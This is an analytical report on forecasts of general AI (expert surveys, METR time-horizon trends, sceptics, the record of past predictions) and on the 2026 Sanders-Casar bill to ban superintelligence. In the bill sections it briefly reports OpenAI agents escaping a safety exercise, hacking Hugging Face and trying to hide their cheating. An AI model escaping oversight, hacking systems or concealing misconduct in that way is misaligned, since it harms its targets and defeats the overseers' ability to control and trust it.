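An averaged curve doesn't show what a typical expert thinks, though people often describe it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls 2047 a median estimate, which might suggest that half the respondents gave an earlier year, but the method doesn't show that. The low end of the curve is even easier to misread. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, but that average may come mostly from a few people with high estimates. In the example, the average for 2030 is 20 percent mostly because of Ana,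 while neither Ben nor Chloe would put it above 10.

The problem at the high end is extrapolation. The last date in the fixed-date version of the full-automation question was 2073, 50 years away, so any estimate for 2116 from those respondents comes from extending the fitted curve 43 years past their final answer.

### Who answers, and what they know

Fifteen percent of the people invited replied, which is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues compared public information on samples of those who replied and those who didn't. The share who worked in industry was 61 percent as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The survey could reach only people who publish, and some of the staff who build the leading models publish little, so it probably underrepresents the people who know most about unreleased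 systems.

That may not have changed the date much, because neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to people's forecasts. But respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

Enthusiasts do not seem to have filled the sample, since only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. But this also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought much about the subject before the survey.

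The choice of experts can change the forecast date as much as the choice of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group that used almost exactly the same definition of HLMI. Most of its members had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Half the group expected HLMI by 2030. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to worry about it and to take up work on its safety, so a survey of safety researchers will tend to find early dates regardless of when HLMI actually arrives.

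Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to forecast it. An insurance company asks an actuary how many of its customers will die of heart disease next year, even though a heart surgeon understands the disease better. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were experts in AI and not in forecasting. They removed answers from about 200 respondents whose probabilities fell over time, such as 50 percent within 10 years and 30 percent within 20. This is impossible because anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20.

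Müller and Bostrom's older survey gives reason for caution about expert forecasts. They asked which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and let people choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 48 percent. Only 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, and fewer chose faster hardware or large datasets, although these three together produced the language models of the next decade.

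The argument for surveying researchers anyway is that no other group is clearly better at forecasting AI. Researchers know which problems their field has solved and which only look solved, and the average of many poor guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, but by less than forecasters who had excelled at geopolitics. That test covered only near-term progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on the arrival of general AI itself.

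### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. Its panel had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The question was about method, not timing, though newspapers took the result as a sign that general AI was far off. A researcher could doubt that bigger models would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2030.

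Those respondents' views are also hard to test. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and on letting models compute for longer before they answer, which some researchers would call scaling up the approaches of early 2025 and others would call a new approach.

The most recent panel estimates of a date come from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of its eighth survey, held in April and May 2026. General AI there means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

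- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 percent. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The panel also includes superforecasters, whose median year was 2047. Most of them earned that title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

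The figure of 2050 is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance makes the probability 40 percent by 2050 (80 percent of 50 percent) and 60 percent by 2065. General AI therefore becomes as likely as not in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

LEAP's definition looks easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. Yet in 2026, after three years of rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a later date than Grace's respondents had given in 2023. One possible reason is that LEAP requires a product on sale and a majority vote, while HLMI only has to be feasible. The two groups of experts also differ. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists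 and 57 worked in industry. The other 157 were economists or research staff at policy think tanks, who may know more about how slowly businesses adopt technology and less about what the next model can do.

Asking experts to predict a vote lets the organisers hold the vote and see who was right, but it also makes the answers easier to misreport. An earlier LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute at first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a critic objected. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

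The panel's answers may already be out of date. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, published a result of 3.1 hours.

Other recent surveys have asked researchers about their concerns and preferences. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. According to the paper, the value of the answers lies in what they show about current perceptions, "not in their predictive power". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half the researchers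 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A legislature can consider that preference without knowing when general AI will arrive, although researchers have no special authority to decide how much risk a society should accept.

### A law that waits for expert consensus

A statute could require AI developers to hold a licence once "the consensus of experts" is that general AI is more likely than not within 20 years. A regulator applying it in late 2023 would look at the survey by Grace and colleagues, the largest available.

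| Result the regulator uses | Years until a 50% chance | Licences required? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, when researchers supplied years | 17 | Yes |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 | No |
| HLMI, when researchers supplied probabilities | 34 | No |
| Full automation of labour | 93 | No |

Every row comes from the same survey in the same month. A regulator that wanted to license developers could cite the top row, and a developer that wanted to avoid a licence could cite any of the others. To prevent that, the statute would have to specify what to ask, whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

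The large sample makes the average forecast more precise, but it doesn't mean that the respondents agree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, 46 percent said a moderate amount and 10 percent said a lot.

Some US courts, including New York's, admit new kinds of scientific evidence only if the relevant experts generally accept the method behind it. It would be hard to get a forecast of general AI admitted under that test. Grace and colleagues themselves write of such judgments that "there are no established methods of making them well".

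A legislature could still use the surveys to decide whether to prepare. Even for full automation, which had the late date of 2116, the forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2037. A government can plan for a one-in-ten chance that machines will be able to do every job within 14 years without a consensus on the median year, just as it can build a flood wall without expecting a flood this year.

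## Today's forecasts of general AI and the record of past ones

Few of the researchers in those surveys had thought much about when general AI would arrive. In late 2026, several of the best-known people who work on that question professionally expected it within about three years. They do not all define general AI the same way, and critics of each forecast doubt either the trend behind it or the expected effects of general AI.

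### Who expects what

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel for the title of Goertzel's 2007 book. On November 25, 2026, Legg said the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 was more than 50 percent and gave a provisional figure of 65 percent, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that also matches exceptional people, such as great composers and physicists.

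Legg was already making forecasts for 2028 in 2011, when he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His new figure is much bolder than the old forecast would now imply. If his odds had risen in a straight line between 2018 and 2028, and no general AI had appeared by late 2026, the chance of it arriving before 2028 would now be less than 10 percent. The rest of Legg's confidence has to come from what he has seen AI do since 2011.

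Demis Hassabis, who founded the company with Legg and runs it, uses a stricter definition and gives a later date. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, reports that he has shortened his forecast from three to five years to two to three. He gave the new forecast in an October interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) puts the date at 2028 or perhaps 2029, with several technical problems still to solve. The company had already said in September that general AI was close, when it opened an institute to debate what comes next, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

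Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass, and a regulator couldn't use the test on a product because every model on sale has already been trained on textbooks that explain the theory. The test assesses a way of building AI, and a system might fail only because too little text from before 1911 was available to train it.

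The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts one at some point in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company has one, roughly, when it would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A company could pass that test and still employ people, just as a bank that would probably give up its tellers before its computers still has a use for tellers.

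In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish member of the group. The group changed its mind after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues work this out as a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

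Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. A legislator who relies on the 2027 forecast therefore relies partly on documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Forecasting platforms let anyone submit predictions. The best known is Metaculus, whose main question on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. For most of 2025, the median forecast was that this would happen in the early 2030s. In spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel forecast 2047 for a system that does not have to do physical tasks but must be on sale and convince most of the panel that it is general AI.

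| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI that can do what people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI worth more to a company than all its researchers | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | One system that passes four tests, including a physical one | Early 2030s |
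| LEAP superforecasters | A product that outperforms top professionals at almost all desk work | 2047, if it arrives this century |

### Extending METR's trend

Many forecasts that general AI will arrive soon rely on METR's measurements of time horizons. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may need much less time.

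On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To find out when AI could do a month-long task at this rate, a forecaster first counts the doublings:

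log₂(167 ÷ 27) = 2.6 doublings

2.6 × 3.6 months = about 9½ months

That gives early September 2027. The same sum for a full working year, and for the slower doubling time of seven months that METR measured over 2019 to 2025, gives these dates:

| Task length | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
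| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human times could make a horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the starting horizon equals 1.2 doublings, so it would move each date in the fast column by only a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, the reanalysis could not test for one possible bias, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

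The choice of tasks has a larger effect. METR's revision *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the task set from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57 percent. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

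Some doublings are also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. This effect can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already an hour.

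### From software tasks to general AI

The extrapolation gives a date for when AI could do month-long software tasks, but a forecaster still has to decide how that ability relates to general AI. Kokotajlo's group faced the same problem with the automated coder, a milestone reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

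That guess can change the date a good deal. Kokotajlo had required an automated coder to have a horizon of three years at 80 percent reliability, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brought the milestone about six months closer.

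METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which most jobs do not. Models are weaker when someone has to judge the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can check the answer, which is a reason to expect this gap to last for a while.

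The best evidence against the extrapolation comes from data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with benchmark results. For the same models, at 80 percent reliability, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

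Some of that gap may come from how people measure the work. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's figure reflects how long its own engineers would take, the same work would count as a much shorter task. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15 percent of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam answers this objection and the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. However, Anthropic has not published comparable data that could settle whether it is far ahead.

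### The sceptics

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta before leaving in late 2025 to start his own company. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving car needs far more practice. He thinks AI needs "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

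LeCun also used to argue that mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will complete 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. This argument is weaker now because models check and correct their work, and a rise from one hour to 27 would be very hard to explain otherwise. His argument about the physical world has held up better, and METR's software tasks do not test it. But that argument is mainly about method, and in 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade, which is earlier than the superforecasters' median.

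Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on problems that don't. His scepticism has held up poorly in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Schmidt was one of the few people to predict how far AI would get in mathematics, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward. Marcus's doubts about everyday reliability are better supported, since the best models still fail some questions about pictures that most people find easy.

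The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving quickly, but doubt that better models will change the economy quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. They argue that hospitals and banks will likewise adopt AI only as fast as they can test it, reorganise around it and work out who is liable. When METR published its new results, Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, according to Newsroom America.

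Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that general AI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would bring sudden economic or social effects by itself. If they are right, a statute that takes effect when general AI arrives might do so when little else is changing. The strongest reply is that AI companies, unlike most workplaces, can adopt their own models immediately. If that speeds up AI research, new abilities could arrive long before hospitals have finished adopting the old ones.

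### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. He also reported how large the errors were. The table includes some of Todd's own forecasts from the LEAP panel, where he was more optimistic than most.

| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
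| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
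| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where OpenAI's announcement came about 28 years before the researchers' median. Todd did little better, giving such a solution a 7 percent chance by December 2027. He blames his early errors partly on how he read test scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, so if progress is steady on that scale, a model that has just gone from 2 to 4 may be much closer to success than it looks.

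Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18. The record is worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which by August had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to rank forecasters, and Todd and AI Forecast Ledger both chose which predictions to grade.

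Some forecasts were close to the results. Participants in Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 tended to expect powerful AI soon. Their median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were also close on most other tests, but they underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points.

Forecast accuracy also seems to depend on what is being forecast. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's results are consistent with the finding on benchmarks, though AI revenue has since beaten most forecasts. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

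A forecaster can be too quick to decide that a forecast was wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is loose because METR had added harder tasks by then. The 12-hour estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

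The AI Futures Project has also graded its own forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. That was the team's single most likely year, but their median years were somewhat later, which many readers missed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to about 75 percent. One of the most aggressive forecasts of 2025 was therefore too fast, but less wrong than most of the cautious ones. It underestimated revenue, giving the leading AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

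### Predictions that came too soon

All of these results concern steps on the way. On general AI itself, the record consists mostly of people who expected it too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous collection, includes these:

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | More likely than not, an "ultraintelligent machine" | 2000 |
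| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

These forecasters worked in the field, and Simon and Minsky both won the Turing Award. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Good said only that his forecast was more likely than not to come true, so its failure alone does not show that his judgment was bad.

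A collection of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out anyone who was right and anyone who expected AI too late. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a more systematic approach and examined 95 predictions made since 1950. More than a third predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later, no matter when they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will check the prediction.

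Today's short-range forecasts differ from Simon's in two ways. Legg and Hassabis will probably still be in their jobs when theirs fall due, and forecasters now have measured trends to extend, which Simon lacked. Forecasts based on measured trends can still be wrong. Moravec extended the growth of computing power and was roughly right about the hardware, but he was wrong to infer humanlike ability from it. Inferring general AI from performance on software tasks is similar to that mistake.

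### What forecasters have to gain

Company leaders have the most obvious reason to say that general AI is near, because the prospect attracts investors and talented people. However, they may prefer a later date when legislators ask whether their company needs a licence. They also know about unreleased models and partly control the outcome, which may be why Todd found them less wrong than people with less to gain.

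People who warn about AI also benefit from forecasts that general AI will arrive soon. The AI Futures Project gets attention and donations because its subject seems urgent, and its best-known scenario has a year in the title. METR sells nothing to the public, but it depends on companies for access to their models and gave Anthropic the right to redact the November assessment. It did disclose that Anthropic had used that right and explained how much the redactions mattered.

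The sceptics also have interests at stake. LeCun's company stands to gain if language models stall. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor have written books critical of AI hype, and Naam's article includes an appeal for paid subscriptions. Superforecasters and survey respondents seem the most neutral, but they have little reason to work hard on the answer, because nobody can score a forecast of 2047 for decades.

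A legislature can consider a forecaster's interests without dismissing the forecast, as a court does with an expert witness. It should give more weight to forecasters who name an event that others can check, give a date within a few years and publish their own errors. The AI Futures Project does well by these criteria, whatever its motives. Hassabis does less well because there is no agreed way to recognise "human-level cognition".

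### Where they actually disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. LeCun said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to solve every possible problem. They could disagree about this and still agree about what machines will be able to do in 2029.

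The forecasters define general AI differently, so several of them could be right at once. By the end of 2027 a system might do most of the cognitive things that ordinary people do, as Legg expects. Two years later it might still be unable to produce a theory like Einstein's, and hospitals might still be arguing about who is liable for its mistakes, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The LEAP panel could then vote in 2047 that a system finally outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work. These forecasts are about different events, so a legislator could not use their average to date any of them.

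Forecasters disagree about whether the trends will continue. The AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. The superforecasters' date makes sense only if progress slows or the last tasks prove much harder than the first. Their recent errors are a reason to move that date closer, but how far is hard to say. If everything happened twice as fast as they expected, 2047 would become 2037. However, their measured errors concern tests and revenue, and the slowest part of reaching general AI may be something else.

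The other real disagreement is about how quickly ability spreads into ordinary work, and Naam's figures help separate AI's current level of ability from its rate of improvement. If the length of task AI can complete at 80 percent reliability started at OpenAI's 12 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in about 35 months, in the second half of 2029. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, even a gap between them as large as the one Naam found would delay the milestone by only about two years. Naam thinks real work improves more slowly, because from June to October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. That evidence covers only a few months at one company, and a legislature could ask other companies for their data.

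## The 2026 proposals to ban or limit AI that matches or exceeds people

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development. The same day, Greg Brockman told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached general AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders and Casar's announcement cited the July attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

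They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, but Casar hopes to revive part of it in the next one.

### "Match or exceed" became "exceed"

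The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before they published the bill. The summary defined artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covered any system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covered any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

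Press accounts of the introduced bill describe a first test that is harder to meet. Cappelletti, whose news agency received the bill first, wrote that the system must exceed human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also used "exceeds". *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) described a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors apparently raised the threshold in the 20 days between announcing the bill and introducing it, so the summary and the press reports both seem to be right, about different versions.

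The change from "a broad range" to "most" may matter as much as the change of verb. Suppose an agency divides cognitive work into 100 domains, and a system beats people in 40, ties with them in 15 and loses in 45. The system is superintelligence under the September 3 wording, because it matches or beats people in 55 domains, which is surely a broad range, but it is not under the introduced wording, because it beats people in only 40, which is not most of the 100.

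The first version used a common definition of general AI to define superintelligence. Senator Rounds had used almost the same words in S. 2604 to define the general AI that he wanted the Pentagon to prepare for, while this proposal, from another senator, would have imprisoned people for building it. The introduced version is closer to ordinary usage, in which superintelligence is a step beyond general AI. But it would still cover a system slightly better than people in 51 domains out of 100, which few researchers would call superintelligent.

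### Whether the ban covers models on sale now

The September 3 wording probably covered the best models of late 2026. They outperform most people at programming, translation, examinations and mathematics, and a jury could easily consider that a broad range. If OpenAI had been tried under that wording, Brockman's remark to reporters would have been evidence against the company.

Under the introduced wording, whether the main ban covers a current model depends on which people the court compares it with. A leading model probably beats the average adult at most reading and writing tasks, but it does not yet beat professionals at most of their work. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The share on which it beat the professional must be smaller, but the index doesn't measure it separately. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond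 reasonable doubt that a model does better than people, so the ban is unlikely to cover any model now on sale. A company planning next year's model could be much less sure that the ban wouldn't cover it.

The bill's second test, about destroying or disempowering humanity, can't be carried out directly. An evaluator would have to test component abilities, such as breaking into networks, designing pathogens, manipulating people and resisting shutdown, and then judge whether together they would be enough. The answer would also depend on how well people could defend against the system. If a system could disable most power grids and the utilities then fixed the weakness, it might no longer count as superintelligence, even though its software hadn't changed.

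Still, this test fits the danger better than the first one. It doesn't require breadth, so it could cover a system that was brilliant at designing viruses but couldn't count the mugs in a picture. It would not cover a system that was modestly better than people at most office work but could not seriously threaten anyone, which the first test would cover.

### One warning sign is enough

The part of the bill most likely to affect companies today is its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but careful article in a libertarian magazine, explains that these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, including a system that a company used only internally.

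Reason and Roll Call between them identify five of the six. There is evidence of most of them in existing models.

| Trait | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Deceiving people | The same agents tried to hide their cheating |
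| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule this out for a new model |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can write new tools for themselves and save them for later use |

The sponsors agree about the first two, saying in a press release quoted by Reason that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already use, and given their statement, the sponsors would find it hard to disagree. It therefore makes little difference to these companies whether the main definition says "match" or "exceed".

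The trait concerning AI research has no exception for augmented AI. Even if a company required a human researcher to approve every experiment, AI that helped her work five times as fast would still greatly accelerate the research. Omitting an exception is reasonable for legislators who worry about speed, because faster research leaves less time to notice mistakes, even with human approval.

The trait of deceiving people covers more than the sponsors can have intended, because a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. A court could exclude poker programs by ruling that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence in the system in question, but every case would then depend on a prediction.

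Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The pause would not affect most medical models, which use far less computation than the largest chatbots. The weapons trait is more likely to restrict them, because a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape a vaccine is useful for designing both vaccines and viruses.

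### A pause that ends when the hiring does

Stan reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold but places extra duties on companies that cross it, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would require them to stop. Leading models are now trained with about a hundred times as much computation, so the pause would also cover many models well behind them.

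The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls the pause "indeterminate", which is fair because few government departments are ever fully staffed. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts after more than three years. A president who wanted a permanent pause could leave some posts unfilled. A president who opposed the law would have to hire hundreds of AI regulators to end the pause, its most disruptive part. The sponsors could fix this by adding a date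 on which the pause would end unless Congress renewed it.

### Whether the definition is precise enough for a crime

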